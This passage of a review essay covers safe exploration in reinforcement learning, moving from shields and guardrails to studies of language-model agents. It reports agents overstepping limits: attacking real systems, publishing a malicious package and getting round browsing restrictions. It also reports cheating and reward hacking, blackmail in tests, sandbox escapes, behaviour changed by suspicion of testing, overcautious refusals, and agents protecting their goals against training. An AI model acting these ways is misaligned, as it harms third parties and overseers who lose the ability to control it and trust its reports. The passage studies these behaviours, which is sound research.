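If the proposal meets the limit, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the nearest permitted action lies exactly on the limit. To find it, add λ × (c + g × a − C) to the quantity being minimised and set the derivative with respect to a to zero. This gives a = a₀ − λg, and putting that into c + g × a = C gives

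λ = (c + g × a₀ − C) / g²

Suppose the robot's proposed action is 1.0, the sensitivity is 0.5, the current cost is 0.8 and the limit is 1.0. The predicted cost is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, which is 0.3 too high. So λ is 0.3 / 0.5² = 1.2, and the corrected action is 1.0 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.4, which lowers the predicted cost to 1.0. With several controls, the layer makes the largest changes to those that affect the cost most. The formula assumes that only one limit matters at a time, which is reasonable for a robot rarely close to two walls at once.

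Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In some, a ball chased a target inside a box, and in the others, a spaceship flew between walls. Across ten training runs per task, the agent with the layer never crossed a boundary. Agents that only lost reward near the walls kept crossing them, and in the spaceship tasks they never learned to reach the target.

Those zeros don't include any violations during data collection. For each task, the network learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions, which ended early if the agent crossed a boundary. The layer also predicts only one step ahead, so Dalal and colleagues set the limits slightly inside the walls to leave room for braking. That works for a ball or a slow robot, but the gas turbine would need a much larger margin.

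### Shields built from written rules

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) derives a way to block unsafe actions from rules written in formal logic. One example is a controller that learns to heat a water tank cheaply. The tank must never run dry or reach 100 litres, and whenever the inlet valve opens or closes, it must stay in that position for three seconds. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out.

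Opening the valve at 95 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but if nobody draws water, three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, and by then the controller can't prevent the overflow. The *shield* therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain before a closed valve may open again.

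A program computes these limits by treating the problem as a game against an environment that makes the worst possible moves. It finds every state from which the controller can always avoid breaking a rule. The shield permits any action that is sure to lead to one of those states and blocks the rest.

The designers have to supply the rules and a rough model of everything the environment might do. The model can leave out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as how much energy the heater uses. But if the real inflow can reach 3 litres per second and the model assumes less, the shield could allow the valve to open at 93 litres, which could add 9 litres and overflow the tank. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) warns that a safety filter keeps acting outside the conditions it was designed for, but its guarantees no longer hold. Alshiekh and colleagues thought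 designers couldn't avoid needing some model in advance, which agrees with the argument about the two unopened doors.

Computing a shield can also take a long time. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites an earlier shield that looked ten steps ahead and took about six hours to compute. The paper's own method analyzes only the situations the agent is about to meet. In a two-player version of the game Snake, it could look 17 steps ahead in under a second, though the computation time still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

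Many shields now limit the chance of harm without ruling it out. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the risk of every action in every state before training, then blocks any whose risk exceeds a threshold such as 1% or 0.1%. In a test on slippery ground beside lava, agents with these shields had a few accidents. An agent without a shield learned the task reasonably well but kept having accidents throughout training.

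### A person who blocks, and a program that takes over

People can often recognise a dangerous action without being able to write a rule for it. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent learn to play Atari games. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the person was permanently replaced by the Blocker, a neural network trained to imitate their decisions. The researchers set it to block doubtful actions too, because missing a catastrophe was worse than blocking a safe action.

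They chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 in each game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths fell from 50 to 1 per 10,000 frames |

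The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by other agents, including one that had earlier learned to seek out the forbidden zone. Road Runner was harder because dying at the right moment let the agent replay the first level, where points were easier to get. An early Blocker prevented this for about 16 million frames, until the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, a position unlike the Blocker's training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths by a factor of 20 but didn't end them.

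Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time as

time per frame × frames watched per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, a person needed about 4.4 hours to collect 120 examples of catastrophes, at 0.8 seconds per frame and one catastrophe every 166 frames. The agent was a beginner and attempted catastrophes often. Once it had learned to avoid them, they came up only once in about 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Examples of what to block therefore take longer to collect if the agent is careful from the start. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from, which would take a person at least a year to watch.

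Newer systems automate more of the work. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent to decide when to take over from a robot, how to correct it and when to hand back control, with a person as backup. In *OSGuard* (2026), a language model judges each action an agent proposes to take on a computer and explains any objections so the agent can try again.

### A bound on the harm from an untried action

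Rules and human judgement both depend on somebody recognising the danger. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, asked whether a machine could limit the chance of harm from an action by considering every theory that fits the data. Suppose the robot wants to use an unfamiliar ramp, and three theories remain:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm if it is true |
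|---|---|---|
| The ramp is dry | 60% | 1% |
| The ramp is damp | 30% | 2% |
| The ramp is icy | 10% | 50% |

The average chance of harm is 6.2%, so a guardrail with a 10% limit would allow the action, which is a serious mistake if the ramp is icy. A more cautious guardrail uses the highest chance of harm among the plausible theories, 50%, and blocks the action. This guardrail resembles Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, except that it only checks actions that another system proposes.

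Theories are ranked from most to least probable, and a theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. With α = 5%, all three theories are plausible. Raising α to 20% rules out the icy ramp theory.

The guarantee relies on the fact that, in Bayesian learning, unlucky data can make the true theory look improbable, but the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If α is smaller than δ times that starting value, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays on the list. While it is on the list, the highest chance of harm predicted by any listed theory is at least as high as the true chance.

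This can require extreme caution. If the true theory starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and δ is 5%, α must be below 1 in 20,000, so even a very improbable theory can be enough to block an action. Bengio and colleagues also proved that, with independent data from an unchanging source, the agent eventually needs to check only the theory with the highest product of probability and harm. But the proof doesn't establish how much data this takes, and an agent's own experience rarely provides independent data.

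One experiment tested the guardrails on ten simulated levers that exploded if the reward was too high, so seeking reward conflicted with staying safe. With a low α, the guardrail rejected nearly everything, and the agent seldom died but earned little. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that simply averaged over the theories, so the experiment doesn't show that the cautious rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many deaths when its limit was 10% per step, because taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of dying.

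That test involved at most 1,024 theories. Theories of the real world would be too large to handle whole and too numerous for any computer to check. Bengio and colleagues expected neural networks to estimate the probabilities, but an agent might find actions whose danger the networks miss. The Road Runner agent found, by trial and error, dangerous actions that its Blocker missed.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) considered whether the estimator itself might come to understate harm in pursuit of some goal. Their guardrail blocks an action if its predicted odds of harm exceed those of abstaining by more than a set amount. They proved that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about the training and about how rare such predictors are. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in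 a coordinated way across many questions, which the training would not reward. The proof doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, so it doesn't establish that the guardrail would recognise an unfamiliar danger. The paper also sets requirements for only part of the system and doesn't provide a finished algorithm.

### Does the agent learn to avoid the action itself?

Blocking unsafe actions can keep an agent from learning to avoid them. Suppose the robot proposes driving into the stairwell, but the shield sends it down the corridor instead, and it earns a reward of 10 for making a delivery. If the learning algorithm credits that reward to the proposal, the robot learns to propose the stairwell again. Alshiekh and colleagues allowed this because the shield would always correct the proposal. They also considered punishing the proposal, but that didn't guarantee that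 the final policy would be free of unsafe actions, so the shield had to stay on either way.

The Snake experiment measured what happens when the shield comes off. Some agents received a penalty of 100 for each action the shield blocked. These are the wins in 1,000 games for agents whose rewards encouraged risky play:

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
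| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, penalty | 741 | 925 |

How an agent had trained hardly mattered while the shield was on. When the shield was off, agents that had trained behind one did clearly worse than the agent that had trained without one and learned by crashing. A penalty for blocked actions closed less than half of that gap. In the quadrotor test, Krasowski and colleagues likewise found that such a penalty raised the reward and made interventions rarer, but they didn't test the agents with the block removed.

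Saunders and colleagues did remove the human blocking for some of their Pong agents, which then played with a penalty for each catastrophe larger than anything they could win. Their catastrophes became rare but didn't stop. The agent that still had its Blocker attempted one about every 80 games, even after it had mastered Pong. When the researchers froze its learning and made it always take its most probable action, the attempts stopped. They concluded that as the network kept learning about other things, it overwrote what it had learned about a danger it seldom met. The dogs had the opposite problem, since they kept jumping the barrier after the danger was gone.

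Gradually removing a shield that blocks unsafe actions may help an agent learn to act without it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) found that agents relied on the shield so heavily that they could not cope when it was suddenly removed, and proposed applying it less and less often. The agent then has to learn partly from real mistakes, so the paper recommends this approach only where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical.

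The best evidence that an agent can do without its block comes from Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*. They trained a humanoid robot in simulation with a filter that corrected unsafe actions and a reward that favoured proposing actions that needed no correction. The real robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. This shows that a policy can learn much of what a block enforces, but the robot no longer had the filter to catch its mistakes.

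Designers can also leave the safety filter in place permanently. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a filter need not lower the best performance an agent can reach within its safety limits. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy learns to avoid being overridden. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) concludes that an agent's dependence on the filter is not a problem if the filter is never removed. That is true as long as the filter works. If the robot reaches a hazard missing from the filter's model, such as an open loading dock, only its own learned behavior can stop it, and an agent that was never penalized for proposing unsafe actions has had little reason to learn to avoid them.

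## Do language-model agents avoid harmful actions they have never taken?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model picks the actions, such as running a command, editing a file or filling in a web form. These agents avoid many harmful actions they have never taken, but they also take some that they had enough information to recognise as harmful. A language model can describe what would happen if it deleted a customer database, even if it has never done so, whereas the delivery robot's estimate for the stairwell stays at zero until the robot falls.

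### What an agent learns before it acts

Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, a stage called *pretraining*. The text includes manuals, accident reports and posts by people who wiped the wrong disk. To predict it well, the model has to learn what commands do and which actions people regretted. It learns this by instruction, as a child does when told that dogs bite.

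Pretraining also teaches bad behavior, because predicting the text of a crime novel well requires some idea of what a blackmailer writes. In tests, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation.

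The developers next train the model on examples of good conduct, including refusals of harmful requests. They also reward it for completing tasks, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. These rewards can undermine the good examples, because the model gets as much reward for using a shortcut that fools the tests (reward hacking) as for honest work. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes a November 2025 Anthropic study in which a model trained on real coding tasks began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to. The study attributed the change to reward hacking.

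Good conduct can carry over to new situations too. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that adding more training on good conduct to the reward stage reduced *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The improvement appeared on a test the company had not used in training.

Fixing one kind of misconduct doesn't prevent every other kind. Anthropic has made substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, but its 2026 case studies describe agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

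### Knowing that an action is harmful, and not taking it

To avoid a harmful action, an agent has to know that actions of that kind do harm, recognise that the action it is considering is one of them, and choose something else. A written quiz tests only the first of these. Anthropic noted that Claude Fable 5 had described price-fixing as unethical, but in a simulated business the model found reasons to take part in it.

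Telling an agent the rule is one way to find out whether it misbehaves out of ignorance or disregard. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity puzzles under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The models could solve a puzzle honestly or cheat, for instance by looking up a published solution. The strictest instructions, which listed the prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Unclear rules may therefore explain some of the original cheating, but not the remaining 8.5%. Four models cheated more with a prohibition than without one. Cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the test equipment.

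The most detailed evidence comes from accidents. Anthropic tested its models on hacking exercises in which a model has to find secret data on a target machine. The instructions said there was no internet access, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the exercises connected. Several models then attacked real systems.

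Anthropic later reran parts of these sessions with altered evidence to see what would have stopped the models. Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly noticed that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the two shared a name and the model could reach it from the exercise network. The model went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so its main failure was in recognising the situation.

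Claude Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking skills, wrote a malicious software package and set out to publish it on PyPI, the public library that most Python programmers install software from. It needed an email address to register. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, then found a free disposable address that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

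Mythos 5 wrote throughout the session that it was in a simulation. But when the researchers showed fresh copies of the model the same computer outputs without the preceding session, the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Stronger hints that the system was real made the model acknowledge possible harm more often but didn't meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

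So the model could recognise the danger and could have stopped. It seems to have failed in how it used its knowledge after many hours of pursuing a goal. The evidence about what it believed is weaker, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what drives its behaviour, and Anthropic's examination of the model's internal activity gave only weak support.

A third model, used only inside the company, spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet. It stopped its attack as soon as it realised its mistake. But when the researchers reran the session from that point, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped only by luck.

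### Tests that nobody has to clean up after

Testing every new agent on a real company's systems could damage them. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolEmu, which uses a second language model to simulate the agent's tools. If the agent issues a command to delete a folder, the second model generates the message a real computer would return, and no files are deleted. Another model then checks the record for dangerous actions by the agent.

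ToolEmu's test set had 144 cases. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of them, and human reviewers judged that about 69% of the failures ToolEmu found would be valid in the real world. Those agents are long out of date, but the method is still useful because it can emulate a new tool from a description, without a working copy. However, the second model, which emulates the tools, can return only the outcomes it predicts. If it doesn't predict that two commands together will ruin a machine, the emulation will show the machine still working.

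Newer tests often use working computer environments. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

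| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These models were all trained on text about the same kinds of harm, so the spread probably comes more from how their developers trained them afterwards. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, more capable models weren't more likely to cheat, and the researchers also blamed training methods. When a user challenged the models about breaking a rule, they called the behaviour wrong less than half the time.

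Even the best score leaves some risk. An agent with an independent 0.8% chance of cheating on each task would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. Most cheating does little damage, though, so this figure doesn't directly measure the risk of catastrophe.

### When the model suspects a test

In tests, Anthropic's newest models are much better than Mythos 5 at staying inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment that an agent is not supposed to leave. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, in a sandbox Anthropic had weakened on purpose, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

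However, Anthropic had reviewers examine Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its behavioural tests, and in 43% of the transcripts they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The range for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company said little about whether this made the model behave better or worse.

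The model's 3.1% violation rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often it suspected a test, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the model never leaves the sandbox when it suspects a test. If it was suspicious in 43% of scenarios, all the violations came from the other 57%, and its rate there was 3.1 / 0.57, or about 5%. That would still be a large improvement on Mythos 5. But in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. With that figure, the rate without suspicion would be 3.1 / 0.04, or about 78%. Neither result is an estimate, because the 43% and 96% figures come from other tests and the assumption is deliberately extreme.

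Suspicion that an environment is simulated could also make a model behave worse. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might be more careful with a real company, or they might wrongly conclude that its systems are simulated too, as Mythos 5 did.

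### What agents have done on real systems

Agents have also caused trouble outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from October's review in which Claude exploited software flaws to run commands on other people's servers, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal and that these cases were much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

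Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. It landed on a page about an unsolved killing and sent the police a tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model as claiming to recall "someone matching the description", although the page gave no description. The police system marked the tip as spam.

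Haiku's instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't ban sending forms. Amodei and colleagues raised the same problem about listing every danger for an agent that runs a power grid. A language model ought to need such a list less, because its training text covers enough police work for it to predict what a false witness statement can do. After these cases, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

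The rate of harmful actions is hard to estimate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found four break-ins, all already known, and nothing else as severe. Most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, so dividing four by 481 million would make the models look far safer than they are.

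Reports from users have the opposite bias, since people rarely post about an agent that caused no problems. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports. A language model classified 622 of them as involving destructive actions and 121 as describing irreversible or critical harm. The reports are good evidence that such complaints are widespread, but they don't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident.

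### Learning from another agent's result

An agent that could learn from other agents' mistakes would need to make fewer of its own. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested a similar idea in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told the agent to report a problem it couldn't solve as specified. In most experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' work.

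These are results for the model that Vaid used most, gpt-5.6-luna. They come from several experiments, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
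| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

Of these, the audit note is the closest to seeing somebody else get hurt. Cook and Mineka's monkeys became wary of a toy snake after watching another monkey's fear, but two-thirds of the agents copied a cheat just after reading that it had been punished. The reviewer's rejections worked better, but agents who saw a rejected cheat were still far more likely to cheat than agents working alone.

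Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and they often cited the acceptance in their reasoning. The record also shows them how to cheat, because it contains code that passes the faulty test. When the cheat is rejected, agents no longer have permission but can still see the method. Cheating also rose from 0% to 14% when agents saw six honest teammates fail, though nobody had shown those agents how to cheat. Perhaps they learned that honest work wouldn't pass.

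An agent can therefore draw the wrong lesson from another agent's bad result. If it is trying to get a passing score, a record of a punished cheat also shows it how to cheat. The warning explained what was wrong with the test and repeated the rule, and it reduced cheating much more when the record hadn't already marked the cheat as accepted. Among agents that saw one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

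Seeing a cheat accepted didn't always have a lasting effect. Agents that had seen one accepted went on to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The models' training hadn't changed, so the influence came mostly from the text in their context.

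Not every model copied the cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model, so which models copy most may depend on the task. All of these experiments involved faulty programming tests. An agent that copies a forbidden shortcut might still refuse to copy a teammate who wiped a server, but Vaid didn't test that.

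### Refusing too much

An agent can avoid every harmful action by refusing every request. Developers try to prevent this, but the more cautious they make an agent, the more harmless requests it refuses.

Some of the caution in current products comes from *classifiers*, programs separate from the model that screen requests and replies. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) announced that questions on some risky topics would go to a weaker model instead. The safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests but triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct triggers, so the share of sessions with false alarms must be lower.

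The next version made the drawback of stricter safeguards easier to see. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that cybersecurity safeguards caused this loss on tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models acknowledges that the classifiers would still block some harmless uses, though fewer than when Fable 5 came out.

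False alarms are hard to avoid because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those but flags 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 1,998. The false alarms may still be worthwhile if missing a harmful request would do far more damage than flagging a harmless one.

A model that is less inclined to refuse will more often help with harmful requests. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model rarely refused harmless requests in ordinary conversation. As an agent without the released product's extra safeguards, it helped with legitimate and borderline security tasks more often than any other model compared, but it also refused malicious requests least often. This pattern looks more like a general shift towards compliance than better judgement, which would improve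 both results.

### Harms that no text describes

People have written at length about breaking into servers, deleting colleagues' files and inventing witness statements, but the situations in these incidents were new. Anthropic admitted that it had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits, and its checks before release did not reveal what Mythos 5 would do. The model's caution failed to carry over to the new situation, even though the harm was familiar.

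A harm that nobody has described would be even harder to avoid, because the agent couldn't have read about it. For example, two new programs might each be safe alone but destroy data when they run together. The agent could still use general categories, such as actions that it can't undo, that affect other people, or that nobody has approved. People extend caution through categories this way, and an agent that hesitates before anything irreversible doesn't need to know exactly what could go wrong. But Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public library, an action that fits all three categories.

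Current tests can't settle how well agents would avoid unfamiliar kinds of harm. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't train on them, but these new scenarios still involve familiar kinds of harm. In emulated tests like ToolEmu, the language model that simulates the tools has learned about danger from much the same text as the agent. A better experiment would use a working simulation of an invented machine, with hazards that follow from its own rules and appear in no document. The agent would see readings that hinted at trouble and would be able to stop or ask for help. Experimenters could then count how many agents stopped before ever breaking the machine, and how many also stopped when the readings were harmless.

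## Will a capable agent refuse to explore for reasons of its own?

A shield or a cost budget limits what an agent does regardless of what the agent prefers. A capable agent might also decline to try something because it foresees the result and doesn't want it. Someone who has never taken cocaine can turn it down because they predict that it would feel good and that they might then care about little else. An artificial agent with enough foresight could do the same, though its refusal would protect whatever goals it had.

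### The untried button

Suppose the delivery robot's supervisors keep a button in the basement that gives the robot a reward of 1,000. Pressing it delivers no parcels. If the robot pressed it for the reward, researchers would call that *wireheading*, which means getting reward by interfering with its source.

*Value iteration*, a standard method, repeatedly updates a table of estimated values, passing some of each state's value back to the states that lead to it. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing the button after 20 steps of driving adds about 122 to the return, while an immediate delivery adds 10. Once that value has spread back through the table, the best policy is to drive to the basement.

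*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) described the same process with drugs on the other side of the world. The value spreads until the agent crosses the world to take cocaine. But the way people learn doesn't force them to do this. Turner argued that this is because the theorems behind such methods rely on conditions that don't hold in the real world. An agent that tried every action would soon kill itself, so real agents leave many things untried, including some that would change what they value.

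The essay covers *policy-gradient* methods such as PPO, which make actions more likely if they led to reward. When an agent gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever produced that behaviour, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up, but doesn't automatically make the agent want reward. If the robot has a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing the button at each step, it has about a 0.1% chance of pressing it in a million steps. Until it presses the button, the reward of 1,000 has no effect on what it learns.

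Later the robot may understand the button well enough to predict that pressing it would make the robot want more presses and stop delivering parcels. If the robot cares about deliveries, it has a reason not to press the button. Turner thought people usually avoid wireheading for the same reason.

Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but that may not make them want reward. Turner pointed out that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly want other things. And if an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, selecting for reward equally selects for reaching the goal.

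The argument depends on the robot being able to predict the button's effects before it first presses it. Under epsilon-greedy, the robot could press the button at random whenever it was next to it, even if it foresaw the effects, and a single press could start the habit. Turner therefore advised keeping the button away from an AI until the AI can predict the effects of pressing it, and compared this to keeping cocaine out of a crib.

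### What foresight protects

One commenter on the essay connected this refusal with ordinary caution. An agent that learns in the real world must be able to reject dropping an anvil on its head without trying it first, and the same ability would let it reject an addictive drug. But the commenter thought Turner's claim was too strong. If every early reward came with a finished task, the agent might come to want finished tasks, reward, or both, and it is hard to predict which.

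Another commenter suggested that an agent might learn to care about reward whether or not it discovers the button. If people rate an AI's work, it can almost always do slightly better by working out what will get the highest rating than by simply doing the job well. It encounters this difference many times in ordinary training. The language models that learned to fool their tests had this kind of experience, so Turner's argument about unexplored actions barely applies to them.

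The researcher Leo Gao agreed with Turner that training need not produce a desire for reward, but argued that an agent can wirehead without one. It might want a particular number in a computer's memory to be large. If that number is its reward, training will strengthen the goal. Whether this happens depends on how powerful the training algorithm is, how easy the tampering is, and which goals the network learns most readily. Gao suggested that people resist wireheading because their reward system is fairly simple and the rest of the brain can get around it by keeping temptations out of reach, and that they become addicted when they fail to foresee a temptation's effect.

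In the discussion that followed, a critic pointed out that training can strengthen only behaviour that occurs. Gao replied that a more powerful algorithm could choose its own experiments, and so might steer the agent towards a reward that the agent would not otherwise have pursued.

Planning raises a further difficulty. An agent with a model of the world can pursue a reward it has never received. If somebody tells it about the button, it can go straight to the basement. But its choice depends on how it scores the futures it predicts:

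| Plan for the day | Predicted reward | Predicted deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Keep delivering parcels | 200 | 20 |
| Press the button once and stop | 1,000 | 0 |

A planner that scores possible futures by reward presses the button, while one that scores them by the number of deliveries does not, even though both predict exactly what the button does.

Methods that don't plan, such as PPO, can also produce agents that track reward. Suppose a network without memory learns to choose the left of two levers because only that one gives reward. If the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps choosing the left until further training changes it. A network that remembers recent rewards, and has trained through many such swaps, can switch after a few failures without further training. So we can't tell whether an agent pursues reward just from knowing that it was trained with PPO.

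Foresight can even lead an agent to seek rewards it doesn't value. Suppose an agent wants raspberries but its trainers reward it for collecting blueberries. If rewards gradually change what it wants, it should avoid blueberries to protect its preference for raspberries. But if training keeps or discards whole policies according to their total score, it should collect blueberries so that its policy is kept. An agent trying to preserve its goals might therefore refuse to explore, or it might do exactly what its trainers reward, depending on how it is trained.

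### Tests of reward-seeking in 2026

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a language model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. Then they measured

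share using double quotes when the grader prefers them − share using double quotes when users prefer them

A positive result means the model follows the grader's preference. The experiment conveyed that preference through documents because a model that read about it in its instructions might detect the test and adjust its behaviour.

The researchers applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later stages sided more with the grader against users, the company's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the results changed much less over the run. This makes it less likely that the later stages had simply become more responsive to documents in general.

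In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the job. The documents said that the grader valued finishing the task and the leadership valued honesty, or the reverse. These are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
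|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was honest mostly when it expected honesty to score well. Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect on two other models. In a test of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

This is a problem for Turner's argument, because the models learned from documents alone which quotation marks the grader preferred. An agent that can read about a reward doesn't have to discover it by chance. But these models had no button that would have rewarded them for abandoning their task, and in the promise test, satisfying the grader required finishing the task. In the debate around *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, one participant doubted that o3 would short-circuit its own reward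 if it could, but still expected training to make capable models at least partly seek whatever that training favours.

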